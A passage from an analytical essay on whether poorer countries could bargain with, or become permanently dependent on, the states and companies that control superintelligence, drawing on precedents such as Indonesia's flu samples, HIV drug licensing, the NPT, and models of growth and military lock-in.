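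Poorer states kept the reserved sites and a claim to part of any future royalties, though commercial mining had not begun by 2025. They have gained more from the convention through control over fish and minerals within 200 nautical miles of their coasts. Those rights lasted, probably because rich coastal states wanted them too. The promise to transfer technology depended on the states that would have to hand it over, and they could do without the agreement.

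### Indonesia's influenza samples

In early 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the World Health Organization (WHO). More people had died of the virus in Indonesia than in any other country. For decades, governments had sent flu samples to WHO laboratories for free, and companies had used them to develop vaccines. Indonesia objected after learning that an Australian company had made a vaccine from an Indonesian strain. Indonesians would probably have been unable to afford or obtain that vaccine in a pandemic.

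Rich countries needed Indonesia's consent because the virus was evolving there, and without recent samples they could not tell whether their vaccines would work. Indonesia could also keep refusing for years with little immediate harm to itself, although critics argued that its refusal endangered everyone, including Indonesians. In 2009, during the negotiations, a different flu virus caused a pandemic, and rich countries had already reserved most of the vaccine. The WHO eventually delivered about 78 million doses to 77 poorer countries, mostly after the worst of the pandemic had passed.

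In 2011 the WHO's members adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. Governments agreed to share flu virus samples, and companies that use the WHO's laboratory network agreed to contribute a total of $28 million a year. Manufacturers that receive samples sign contracts promising vaccines or other help in a pandemic. These contracts cover about a tenth of expected vaccine production. The money has arrived, but no flu pandemic has tested the promise of vaccines, and a government could still stop a factory on its territory from exporting them. The framework covers only influenza, so it did not help with COVID-19.

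Indonesia got binding contracts, which the non-nuclear states did not get in 1995, by withholding flu virus samples that nobody else could supply. This kind of leverage may not last, because laboratories can already make a flu virus from its genetic sequence and so need physical samples less than they did in 2007. If a superintelligence designed one vaccine against every strain, its owners might not even need to know which strains were circulating in Indonesia.

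### The UN's panel and dialogue on AI

Poorer states have also used their votes to gain a formal role in discussions of AI. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and an annual meeting of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. One of the two co-chairs of each body must come from a developing country. No country may have more than two experts on the panel. Eight of the current members come from African countries, two from the United States and two from China.

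The United States called the two bodies a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate and demanded a vote on the panel's members. It lost 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. So poorer states can create an institution that a producer state opposes, but they gave these two very little power. The panel cannot recommend policies, neither body may deal with military AI, and both must rely on existing UN resources and voluntary donations. The General Assembly can reconsider their future in its session starting in September 2027.

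In a preliminary report published in July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that most countries depend on AI systems they cannot build, inspect or audit. Independent advice could help these countries bargain, because a government that cannot tell what a model does is likely to pay too much for it or overlook a dangerous condition in the contract.

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue in Geneva that month, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, called for rules that share AI's benefits. The co-chairs' summary, published in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, supports investment, cooperation and access to technology, but it doesn't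 commit any government to provide them.

Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concludes that the UN process can't bind the United States or China but could help other countries coordinate. Costa Rica, for example, suggested that willing countries agree on a minimum set of compatible rules by 2027. If fifty countries then demanded the same safety tests, a company that refused would lose fifty markets. The threat would be weak if those markets were poor, and the countries might drop the demand once the company threatened to withdraw its AI.

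### The case that poorer states can shape AI rules

Abungu and colleagues argue that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil, and coalitions of developing countries, could do a lot to prevent a global catastrophe caused by AI. Their three technical reasons are that developers might train dangerous models in data centres in these countries, depend on workers there to rate models' answers, or release open models that local engineers could make more dangerous. Governments in these countries could therefore make AI safer by regulating what happens on their territory.

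Workers look like a weak source of leverage, since developers can hire them in many countries. The argument about open models has become stronger since 2023, because these models have become much more capable. But they give a country leverage mainly by making it a possible source of harm, and producer states might respond by restricting them.

Abungu and colleagues also argue from history that developing countries have often changed international rules. Besides the NPT and the Doha declaration, they cite the 2015 Paris Agreement on climate change. India led the demand that rich countries accept stricter duties than poor ones, and under the final text, rich countries should take the lead in cutting emissions. But India was the world's third-largest emitter, so an agreement without it would have achieved much less. Malawi could have made the same moral argument, but its absence would have weakened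 the agreement far less.

Abungu and colleagues also warn that poorer countries might use their influence to make AI less safe. Governments that believed highly capable AI was essential for development might support weak international rules and attract developers with lax laws at home. Abungu and colleagues therefore want negotiators to include these countries early and inform their governments about the risks. This advice assumes that the rest of the world needs poorer countries' cooperation.

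### Whether the controllers would still need consent

Foreign approval has saved the United States a lot of money. Its allies paid about $54 billion of the roughly $61 billion cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Security Council had authorised. They paid far less towards the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which the Council had not authorised. Shortly before that invasion, Turkey's parliament refused to let American troops attack from Turkish territory, despite an offer of about $6 billion in grants. The Americans invaded from Kuwait instead. A state with superintelligence might not need other countries' money, troops or territory, in which case their approval would save it much less.

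A state that controls superintelligence might still want other countries' approval. Its own voters may care whether foreigners see its actions as legitimate, and so may the potential allies of a rival producer state. Governments also like prestige. But even if the controller wanted votes, it might not have to offer anything in return. A country whose hospitals and banks relied on the controller's AI might vote as asked for fear of losing access, so it would gain no leverage from its vote even though the controller valued it.

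Arms control offers a stronger reason to seek consent. If the United States and China agreed to limit dangerous AI, each would want to know that nobody was training it secretly in a third country, so they would need inspectors wherever a large data centre could operate. At first they would need permission from the United Arab Emirates, India and a few others. But if computing costs kept falling as fast as Genewein and colleagues estimate, almost any government could afford to host such training within several years, and many more countries would have to sign.

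This need would last only as long as the two powers could not enforce the limits alone. A superintelligence might find hidden data centres from satellite images, electricity use or intercepted messages, and its owners could threaten to disable them remotely. They could also stop selling chips to countries that refused inspections. Poorer states would have most leverage while the two powers still needed inspectors to visit sites in person. The history of the NPT suggests that they should then agree to inspections for a limited period, so that they can bargain again when it ends.

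Rich countries also have reasons to prevent disorder abroad, because it can bring them epidemics, refugees and terrorism. A government can use some of these dangers as leverage, as Turkey did with refugees. But Malawi can't credibly threaten to let its own people die of a new disease unless someone pays for a hospital. The risk of the disease spreading may still persuade rich countries to build the hospital, so people in poorer countries could benefit from aid even if their governments had no power to set its terms. Superintelligence could weaken this motive too, if it gave its owners vaccines within days and machines to guard their borders.

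### No vote in the producer states

Poorer countries' votes at the UN give them no say over the institutions that can tax or restrain AI companies. If AI took millions of American jobs, Americans could elect politicians who would tax Anthropic and OpenAI and share out the money, but Bangladeshis who lost work to the same technology couldn't vote in those elections. China's citizens can't vote out their government, but it has much more reason to fear unrest among them than unrest in Bangladesh.

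In 2025 the Trump administration closed the US Agency for International Development and cancelled most of its programmes, including many for HIV and malaria. The people abroad who lost treatment could not vote against the officials responsible. Some members of Congress objected, however, and some programmes survived. Abungu and colleagues expect that many citizens of rich countries, some of which have large immigrant communities, would dislike seeing poorer countries shut out of decisions about AI. These voters could become important allies, but they would also have their own jobs and taxes to think about.

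## Digital colonialism and extractive licensing

A government would still want access to superintelligence even if its workers, minerals and votes were worth little to the owners. Premise 3 is that the owners would set the terms of that access and could change them later. Critics of the technology industry already describe poorer countries' relations with American companies in much this way, and many call those relations colonial.

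### What critics call digital colonialism

Kwet (2019), in *Digital colonialism*, used South Africa to argue that American companies control poorer countries by owning the software, hardware and networks they rely on. Ownership lets the companies charge rent and watch what users do. A later essay by Kwet, also titled *Digital colonialism*, defines the term as the use of digital technology to dominate another nation or territory politically, economically and socially. One of its examples is schooling in South Africa, where Microsoft has contracts with at least five of the nine provincial education departments. Kwet expects children who learn on donated devices to prefer the same company's software as adults.

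In *The Costs of Connection* (2019), Nick Couldry and Ulises Mejias argue that companies now take records of people's lives as colonial powers took land, often after people click to accept terms that hardly any of them read. Birhane (2020), in *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa*, describes lenders that judge borrowers by their browsing history, "likes" and location. Birhane also argues that imported software holds back local products, and cites an estimate that Nigeria imports 90 per cent of the software it uses. Birhane objects to a business model rather than to AI as such, and praises a Kenyan researcher's model that detects disease in cassava plants.

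In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) extend the argument to AI that matches humans at almost any intellectual task. They think such AI could concentrate political power and the supply of knowledge unless its ownership and its developers' incentives change.

### Dependency theory

These writers owe a good deal to dependency theory, a body of Latin American work on why trade with industrial countries had not made the region rich. Prebisch (1950), in *The Economic Development of Latin America and its principal problems*, divided the world into industrial centres and a periphery that sold them food and raw materials. British trade prices showed that a given quantity of raw materials bought only 63 per cent as many manufactured goods in the 1930s as in the 1860s. This suggested that the periphery was not sharing in the centres' technical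 progress, although standard theory predicted that it would, because manufactured goods would get cheaper.

If productivity rose by 20 per cent on farms and 60 per cent in factories, and prices fell in line with costs, people in both sectors could buy 40 per cent more finished goods. In Prebisch's alternative case, incomes rise by 20 per cent on farms and 80 per cent in factories, so people in industry can buy 68 per cent more but farmers only 12 per cent more. Prebisch thought this happened because factory workers won raises in booms and had unions to defend them in slumps. Farm workers were less organised, so they bore most of the fall in incomes.

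The 63 per cent figure probably exaggerates the decline. Prebisch acknowledged that manufactured goods had improved in ways the price index did not measure, and British import prices included freight, which had become much cheaper. The farmers in the example also end up better off than they started, so the theory supports the fear of falling behind much more than the fear of becoming poorer.

The sociologists Cardoso and Faletto (1979), in *Dependency and development in Latin America*, are more concerned with control. They distinguish underdevelopment, which is about what an economy can produce, from dependence, which is about where people make decisions about it. Argentina and Brazil had begun to make their own industrial machinery, but foreigners still controlled much of their industry. Cuba had gained some freedom to make its own decisions without becoming rich. Cardoso and Faletto also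 insist that foreign control works through domestic groups that benefit from it. With AI, these might include a company that resells a foreign model to the government, or a president who uses the model to watch the opposition.

### Whether the word covers too much

The historian Quinn Slobodian argues in The Ideas Letter's *Digital Bandung* that calling the power of transnational corporations an empire adds little to the analysis. Long before the internet, poorer countries worried that foreign companies would withdraw their investments. Colonial trade was also an exchange, however unequal, and people today get pleasure from their phones. Few people notice a company collecting their data, whereas it was hard to overlook being ruled by a colonial governor.

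Arun (2025), in *‘Data Colonialism’ and the Political Economy of Big Tech*, is more sympathetic but thinks the comparison with land or oil can mislead. Data has no raw form, because somebody has to choose the categories, and putting people in the wrong ones can harm them as much as taking their information.

I think Slobodian is largely right about the word "colonialism." Kwet's evidence includes American dominance in search engines, office software and phones, but that dominance is about as strong in Germany as in Ghana, and it does not make Germany a colony. But some of the complaints behind the word are serious, and each can be true without the others. A country may depend on a supplier, pay a monopoly price, get an unfair share of a deal that still benefits it, or be at the supplier's mercy.

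### A price for access

Suppose access to a superintelligence is worth $10 billion a year to a country, and the best free alternative, perhaps an open-weight model, is worth $7 billion. The seller can charge up to $3 billion a year, because at any higher price the country would do better with the free alternative. If that alternative disappears, the seller can charge up to $10 billion.

| $ billion a year | Value of access | Value of free alternative | Highest price | Country keeps at that price |
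|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| Alternative disappears | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Both become ten times as valuable | 100 | 70 | 30 | 70 |
| Only the superintelligence does | 100 | 7 | 93 | 7 |

Extractive licensing means selling access on terms that take most of the buyer's gain. At the starting point, a price of $2.9 billion is already extractive, since the gain from the deal is only $3 billion, but it does the country little harm. In the last row, the seller takes $93 billion and the country falls far behind, but it still has as much as before. It becomes poorer only if it loses its alternative to the deal.

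The country's dependence on the seller is the amount it would lose if the seller cut it off, which is $3 billion a year if it has the alternative and $10 billion a year if it doesn't. These amounts are the same even if the seller charges nothing.

A seller can charge monopoly prices only if it has no competitors. If the service cost $1 billion to run and several companies offered equally good versions, competition would push the price towards $1 billion. A single seller could ask for ten times as much if there were no free alternative.

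Exploitation can benefit both sides, as the philosopher Alan Wertheimer stressed in *Exploitation* (1996). If the free model were no longer available and the seller charged $9 billion, the country would still gain $1 billion by signing. Its government might sign eagerly and still have good reason to complain about the price. The economist Joan Robinson remarked in 1962 that being exploited was far less miserable than not being exploited at all, and a country that the seller ignored would miss out on even the $1 billion gain.

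In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit defines domination as the power to interfere in someone's choices at will, whether or not anybody uses it. A kind master still dominates a slave, who has to keep the master's favor. Under this definition, domination has little to do with price. A company that gave a country its AI for free would dominate the country if it could end the service whenever it liked and the country could not manage without it. If a company instead charged an outrageous sum for a model that the country could download and keep, the country would be poorer, but the company would have no further power over it.

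### Charging each country what it can pay

A seller can take all of its customers' gains from access only if it can charge each customer a different price. Suppose access is worth $3 billion to one country and $1 billion to a poorer one, and serving them costs almost nothing. If the seller had to set one price, it would charge $3 billion and leave the poorer country out. If it could bargain with each country separately, it would sell to both and collect up to $4 billion. Separate prices would give the poorer country access but might leave it with almost none of the benefit.

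AI developers are interested in this kind of pricing. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, a post from January 2026, predicts that licensing, intellectual property deals and outcome-based pricing will "share in the value created". After reports that the company would claim part of its users' discoveries, an OpenAI researcher said the post referred to partnerships with large organisations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries*. Such partners could include health ministries. In July, OpenAI's finance chief urged businesses to compare the cost of AI with the value of the work it completes instead of buying the cheapest model. Axios' *OpenAI's CFO pitches a new way to measure AI's value* (2026) points out that OpenAI's models are among the most expensive.

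So far, competition has kept prices low in poorer countries. In November 2025 OpenAI began giving people in India a free year of a paid ChatGPT plan, while Google and the search company Perplexity gave away subscriptions through Indian phone networks. These companies want users and may charge more once they have them, but for now an Indian student can turn down any one of them and lose little.

### Data, minerals and loyalty

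The owner of a superintelligence might have little use for a poor country's money and could ask for other things instead. The government in the example would give up any combination of these that it valued at less than the $3 billion it gained. Because the valuation is the government's own, a president who cares little about patients' privacy will trade away their medical records for little in return, even if the patients would have refused.

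American health agreements show what a powerful supplier may ask for, although they cover medicines and money rather than AI. After closing its aid agency in 2025, the United States began offering poorer countries multi-year agreements that combined health funding with access to data or disease samples. Kenya signed one in December 2025. The United States was to provide up to $1.6 billion over five years, and Kenya promised to raise its health spending by $850 million. Within days, Kenya's High Court suspended the parts on transferring health data, after a consumer group argued that they threatened patients' privacy.

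Zimbabwe pulled out of talks with the United States on a $367 million health aid agreement in February 2026. Its government objected that it would have to share samples and data without any guarantee of getting the medicines developed from them. Indonesia had made the same complaint about flu samples in 2007. The United States responded that it would wind down its health aid to Zimbabwe, whose patients had no other donor of that size.

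Suppliers may also ask for minerals. In December 2025 the State Department tied grants for Zambia, a major copper producer, to cooperation on mining and to business reforms. In February 2025, Reuters reported that American negotiators had raised the possibility of cutting off Ukraine's access to Starlink, the satellite internet service its army relied on, unless it agreed to a minerals deal. Starlink's owner, Elon Musk, denied the report. Ukraine signed a minerals agreement that April, on better terms than the first drafts.

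A government may also have to buy from particular companies. Lesotho gave Starlink a ten-year licence in April 2025, while it faced a threatened American tariff of 50 per cent. Its government hoped the licence would show goodwill in the tariff talks, according to an American diplomatic memo obtained by the *Washington Post*. Washington now promotes exports of a complete American "AI stack", from chips to applications. *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies* (Ahmad, 2026) calls this a gated alliance for countries that accept American export controls and a veto over how they use the technology. China offers an alternative. In July 2026 it announced a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation with 29 founding members and promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years.

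A powerful state can also demand foreign policy concessions in exchange for access to its markets or technology. Under a trade agreement that Malaysia signed with the United States in October 2025, Washington can notify Malaysia of import restrictions on third countries that Washington considers relevant to American economic or national security. Malaysia must then adopt measures with a similar effect or agree on a timetable for them, in a way that respects its sovereign interests. Malaysia accepted this to limit American tariffs. A country that relied on American AI for its hospitals and power grid would have even more reason to accept such terms.

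### The right to switch a service off

The condition that matters most for domination is the supplier's right to suspend the service, which may look like a routine clause. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off email and other services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the European Union sanctioned it. India had not. Nayara went to court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services within about a week.

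The Nayara case is mildly encouraging. Microsoft has employees, customers and property in India, so it had reason to worry about an Indian court. Malawi's courts would have much less power over a company with no office there. In June 2026, the Commerce Department's directive led Anthropic to withdraw two models. No foreign court would have helped, because the company had to obey its own government first.

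Ahmad, writing in Pakistan, compares AI access to Atoms for Peace, the programme announced in 1953 under which the United States shared civilian nuclear technology with countries that accepted its oversight. Pakistan's own experience with American arms is a closer precedent for the loss of bargaining power. A 1985 US law allowed military and economic aid to Pakistan only if the president certified each year that the country had no nuclear explosive device. Presidents did so while Washington needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. In 1990, the year after that army left, Washington needed Pakistan less, and President George H. W. Bush declined to certify. The United States then withheld 28 F-16 fighter jets for which Pakistan had already paid over $600 million. Pakistan's nuclear programme had also advanced by then, so the reduced need for its help may not explain the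 whole change.

### HIV drugs and compulsory licences

Poorer countries have forced down a monopolist's prices before. In 2000 Western companies charged more than $10,000 per patient for a year of the standard three-drug HIV treatment. In February 2001 the Indian manufacturer Cipla offered a version to the charity Médecins Sans Frontières for $350. India did not yet grant patents on medicines themselves, so its companies had learned to copy them.

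Brazil gave free treatment to everyone who needed it, but the government could not afford Western prices for long, so it threatened to issue compulsory licences, which let a manufacturer make a patented drug without the patent owner's consent. In March 2001 Merck cut the prices of two drugs by roughly 60 per cent. In August Roche cut the price of another by 40 per cent, nine days after the health minister announced that a state laboratory would make it. Brazil's president at the time, Fernando Henrique Cardoso, had co-written *Dependency and development in Latin America*.

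The threat worked because the laboratory could make the drugs and Brazil was willing to anger the United States, which had challenged Brazil's patent law at the World Trade Organization but dropped the case in June 2001. The Doha Declaration that November made such threats safer by confirming that governments had the right to issue these licences. In 2007 Brazil issued one for Merck's drug efavirenz. Merck had offered to lower its price from $1.59 a pill to $1.10, but Indian copies cost about 45 cents.

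Companies could retaliate against compulsory licensing by withholding newer products. In 2007, after Thailand issued a compulsory licence for an HIV drug made by Abbott, the company withdrew its applications to sell seven new medicines there. Abbott later cut the drug's price in more than 40 countries, including Thailand, so the Thais also gained something. Similar retaliation by an AI company would be far more worrying if its next model made the last one nearly useless.

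A compulsory licence would do little to help a country copy an AI service that runs on foreign servers. To get a patent, a drug company has to publish how its invention works, and a competent chemist can then make the drug. But an AI company can keep its model's parameters secret and let customers see only the answers. Arun notes that contract and trade secret law lets technology companies keep exclusive control of what they hold. Even if Malawi's parliament let everyone in the country copy a superintelligence, they would not have the parameters they needed to do so. Kwet describes a similar problem with free software, whose licences let anyone study and change it. Those rights were of little use to customers once companies began to run programs on their own computers and sell access over the internet.

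Governments would have a few weaker substitutes. They could seize a copy of a model that a company kept in a local data centre, but this would give the company a reason to keep its best models at home. They could also allow local firms to distill a foreign model, even if its terms of use forbid it. Distillation comes closest to making a generic drug, though the supplier can respond by limiting access.

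Compulsory licences would work much better for some of what a superintelligence invents. If it designed a malaria vaccine or a cheaper battery, factories in India might be able to copy the product without access to the AI. The AI's owner could prevent this by selling only finished goods that were hard to reverse-engineer, but it could hardly do so with every medicine. Poorer countries might therefore get many of the material benefits of superintelligence while remaining dependent for continuing services, such as running a power grid or defending a bank against hackers.

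Drug companies now sometimes offer low prices before anyone threatens them. Gilead's lenacapavir, a twice-yearly injection that prevents HIV, has a US list price of more than $28,000 a year. Gilead has licensed manufacturers to supply 120 low- and middle-income countries, not including Brazil, and two of those manufacturers have agreed to sell it for about $40 a year from 2027. Malawi might likewise get AI almost free because it can pay so little, while a middle-income country might pay much more.

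### How much innovators usually keep

The best general evidence against the prediction of extractive licensing is that inventors have rarely kept much of the value of their inventions. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, Nordhaus (2004) estimated that innovators captured about 2.2 per cent of the total benefit from innovation in American business outside farming between 1948 and 2001, and that most of the rest went to consumers.

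In Nordhaus's model, an invention lowers the cost of making something, and the inventor keeps a fraction of the saving. If the cost falls from 100 to 60, an inventor who can keep 7 per cent of the saving will charge 62.80, and customers save 37.20. Competitors then imitate or improve on the invention, and the inventor's share shrinks by about a fifth each year, to below 1 per cent after ten years.

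Nordhaus estimated the 7 per cent from how profit margins moved with productivity growth, and took the rate of decline from research on how long companies keep renewing patents. His estimates of the overall share ranged from 1.3 to 3.3 per cent, depending on the assumptions. He could not estimate both the starting share and the rate of decline from the same data, so these figures are less certain than the narrow range suggests. But even a share several times as large would be far from extractive.

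The estimate includes only profits above the normal return on investment, so it leaves out some of what customers pay. If an AI company invested $1 trillion in data centres and the normal return was 10 per cent, the first $100 billion it earned each year after running costs would not count as captured profit. Nordhaus also averages across very different industries. NBER's summary of the work, *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), notes that drug companies with strong patents may keep a large fraction of the gains.

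An average for the United States also doesn't measure how much of the gain reached other countries. Nordhaus measures prices relative to the cost of labour and other inputs, so his method doesn't distinguish a fall in prices from a rise in wages. Either helps an American worker in much the same way, but a Bolivian customer gains only from lower prices. Prebisch complained that the industrial centres kept their productivity gains as higher incomes instead of passing them on through lower prices. If superintelligence replaced most workers, less of the gain could go to wages in rich countries, and its division between owners and customers would matter more.

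To keep most of the value, AI sellers would have to start with a larger share of the benefit than Nordhaus found and lose their advantage more slowly. If they started with 70 per cent instead of 7, but their advantage eroded at the usual speed, they would end up with about 22 per cent overall. To keep the full 70 per cent, they would have to stop the erosion entirely by preventing copying and distillation, staying ahead of free models and avoiding being undercut by another producer state. Nordhaus doubted that information businesses could do this, because information costs a lot to produce and very little to reproduce. Compiling a rival to the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* had once taken many scholars, but by 2004 people could read encyclopaedias online for free. A superintelligence that never left its owner's servers would be harder to copy than an encyclopaedia, but its owner would still have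 to compete with anyone who built another.

A supplier could also hold a great deal of power while capturing a small share of the value. Microsoft probably collected only a tiny fraction of what email was worth to Nayara Energy, but it could cut the refiner off in a day.

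## Whether the dependence would be permanent

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons in 1945, but the Soviet Union had them by 1949. Britain's lead in manufacturing lasted much longer, but it also ended. A lead ends when followers learn what the leader knows, or when the leader runs out of improvements to make. Premise 4 is that a lead in superintelligence would not end, and that poorer states would face lock-in, a distribution of power that those at the bottom can no longer change.

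Lock-in is hard to define. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), William MacAskill points out that a society might stay the same for ever because its rulers never choose to change it, although they could. Defining lock-in as a condition no one can escape would leave this case out. The distinction matters less for a poor state. Malawi's position would be locked in if Malawians could do nothing about it, even if some future American president could. Holden Karnofsky has argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he lists this claim among the weakest in his case.

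### Outgrowing the rest of the world

Suppose a country produces 25 per cent of the world's output, about the American share today, and grows by 30 per cent a year while everyone else grows by 3 per cent. The ratio of its output to everyone else's starts at one third and rises by about 26 per cent a year (1.30/1.03 ≈ 1.262). A 90 per cent share means a ratio of 9, or 27 times the starting ratio, which takes about 14 years to reach (ln 27 / ln 1.262). A 99 per cent share means a ratio of 99 and takes about 25 years.

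| Years | Leader's output | Everyone else's output | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 75 | 25% |
| 5 | 93 | 87 | 52% |
| 14 | 984 | 113 | 90% |
| 25 | 17,641 | 157 | 99% |

The rest of the world doubles its output in those 25 years, so it falls very far behind without becoming poorer. It could also recover. If the two growth rates swapped, its share would be back at 75 per cent after another 25 years.

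If a follower copies everything the leader does 20 years late, the leader is 1.8 times as rich when both grow at 3 per cent a year, and 190 times as rich when both grow at 30 per cent. The relative gap stops widening once the follower is growing as fast as the leader, and it closes if the leader runs out of things to invent. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* predicts that middle powers would never catch up if AI could rapidly improve itself. But rapid self-improvement would keep them behind permanently only if they could not copy the leader or the improvements never ended.

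Tom Davidson's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025), which he calls speculative, considers growth that keeps accelerating. Once AI and robots can do all work, a country can turn its output into more workers, who produce more output. Davidson illustrates this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), in which Y₀ is a country's starting output and k is a constant. Under this equation, a country's growth rate is proportional to its output. If one bloc starts with an output of 60, another starts with 40 and k is 0.001, they grow at first by 6 and 4 per cent a year. After 16 years the larger bloc produces 1,500 and the smaller one 111, and the larger bloc's share of their combined output has risen from 60 to 93 per cent. Within another year the equation gives the larger bloc infinite output, so it can only describe growth before physical limits set in.

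The same equation implies that a country with a quarter of world output would lose to the rest of the world if the other countries traded freely with one another. Davidson concludes that the leader would need more than half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution. If the ratio of American output to everyone else's rose by the same factor, the United States would have about 70 per cent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

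A leading country would lose a lot by cutting off trade, because no country can make everything it needs. But Davidson thinks it might accept that loss. If output everywhere fell to a third of its previous level, a country whose economy doubled every year would recover in less than two years.

Davidson finds it harder to dismiss the possibility that other countries would catch up by copying. The leader has to discover new technologies, but followers can buy a robot and take it apart. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. An American AI might show German workers how to build robots in German factories, which would leave Germany with the robots. To prevent this, the US government would have to block sales that would make Americans richer. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the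 rest of the world only through a large, coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. The most likely version is an American-led alliance trying to outgrow authoritarian states. The German example offers poorer states only limited comfort, because a country like Malawi has few factories for an American AI to direct.

A country with a temporary lead might make it permanent by claiming resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. If a country with 90 per cent of world output took 90 per cent of the energy available in the solar system, it could keep that share even after everyone else had learned all it knew. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids national claims in space, but the history of seabed mining suggests that a powerful state may ignore such a rule once breaking it becomes profitable.

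*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), uses simulations to examine when a head start in AI fades. Two blocs compete in the model, and one begins with a head start of 3 to 24 months. Its lead can then grow because better AI may speed up AI research, wider use may teach developers how to improve it, and extra income may pay for more chips. In about a fifth of the 4,000 runs, the two blocs converged. In 39 to 62 per cent, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responded, the leader had at least 100 times the follower's income within 20 years. That gap widens about as fast as the one between countries growing at 30 and 3 per cent a year.

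Sytsma drew the strength of each effect at random from a wide range, so these percentages are not forecasts. In over 60 per cent of the range for technology, a lead in AI quality reinforces itself, and these cases produced 96 per cent of the hundredfold gaps. A narrower range would therefore have given very different results.

The simulations are more informative about when a follower can still act. Sytsma let the follower respond once the leader was five times as rich, for example by restricting the leader's chips and supplies. Strong restrictions prevented 93 per cent of the hundredfold gaps when AI quality did not reinforce itself, but only 12 per cent when it did. Poorer states could not impose such restrictions in either case.

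Even a hundredfold income gap would not by itself make dependence permanent. Average income in the United States is already more than 100 times that of Malawi at market exchange rates. US average income was about 19 times South Korea's in 1960 and is now a little over twice as high. South Korea closed most of that gap by selling manufactured goods to richer countries, an option that full automation would remove.

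### Military superiority

A country might not need to outgrow the others if it could defeat them. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (Amadori et al., 2025) argues that once AI does most AI research, the country whose AI is best at that research will pull ahead in everything else, including weapons. It forecasts that the superpowers will race towards superintelligence unless governments agree to prevent it. One superpower might then achieve dominance that nobody could challenge, a country that saw itself losing might attack while it still could, or people might lose control of the AI. Only the first outcome would leave poorer states permanently dependent on another state, so the argument for lock-in also depends on the race ending without such an attack or a loss of control.

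Amadori and colleagues are pessimistic about middle powers. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay an AI programme by withholding chips or equipment, but the superpowers could probably build their own supply chains within a few years. Some middle powers have nuclear weapons, but these would be poor at deterring gradual progress in a laboratory, because it is hard to say which advance would justify using them and even the first use would be a major escalation.

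Amadori and colleagues use the term "Vassal's Wager" for allying with one superpower and hoping that it wins. For the wager to succeed, the superpower would have to build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a devastating war. It would then have to respect its ally's sovereignty, even though the ally could not force it to. Poorer states could make the same wager, but most would have less to offer a superpower before the race was decided. A follow-up paper, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, proposes a treaty among middle powers instead.

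Other researchers doubt that superintelligence would bring such complete military superiority. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some fear a superintelligence could find a rival's nuclear submarines or stop its missiles, but the political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat even a superintelligence. Others expect spies to make any advantage short-lived. The size of the lead also matters. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* points out that China would probably keep its power if its AI always stayed nearly as good as America's, even if America reached superintelligence first.

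If Fearon is right, neither the United States nor China could conquer the other, and poorer states could still bargain with each by threatening to turn to its rival. But a nuclear deterrent mainly protects the country that has it. India and Pakistan have one, while Nigeria would need another country to risk nuclear war on its behalf.

### Forbidding others to build it

The first states to have superintelligence could also try to stop everyone else from building it. They would have a selfish reason, since a monopoly is worth more than a lead, and a good safety reason, since anyone with a superintelligence might be able to design a plague.

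The obvious precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which allows only five members to keep nuclear weapons. Ukraine gave up the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for security assurances from the United States, Britain and Russia, but Russia invaded it in 2014.

A monopoly on superintelligence could restrict other countries far more than a monopoly on nuclear weapons. A country without nuclear weapons can still develop its own vaccines, batteries and computers. If further progress in these fields required a superintelligence, a country that could not build one would have to wait for whatever the owners chose to release. Its technology might keep improving, but the owners would decide how fast and in what direction.

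Such a prohibition would probably work best against poorer states. In a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Miles Brundage notes that the Soviet Union blatantly violated the treaty against biological weapons, but that norms against these weapons seem to have slowed their spread to minor states. Brundage also suggests ways to make countries comply with future AI rules, including chips with a remote off switch. Such a switch would seriously threaten a country that imported all its chips, but would threaten China much less if it made its own.

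Falling computing costs would make the prohibition harder to enforce, because inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary office buildings as well as giant data centres. The owners would need their superintelligence to do this, and they would have to monitor other countries very closely for as long as they wanted to keep the monopoly.

The nations that control superintelligence could forbid others to build it and still let them use it cheaply. Such a ban would therefore threaten poorer states' control over their own affairs more directly than their living standards.

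### Leicht's permanent periphery

Leicht describes how countries could grow richer and still lose nearly all their influence. A common fear in San Francisco is that AI will create a permanent underclass of people who own no part of it, and Leicht applies this fear to the 193 countries without a frontier developer. Leicht thinks Americans are better protected than they realise, because they can vote for a government that taxes the AI companies and has some say over who gets the AI.

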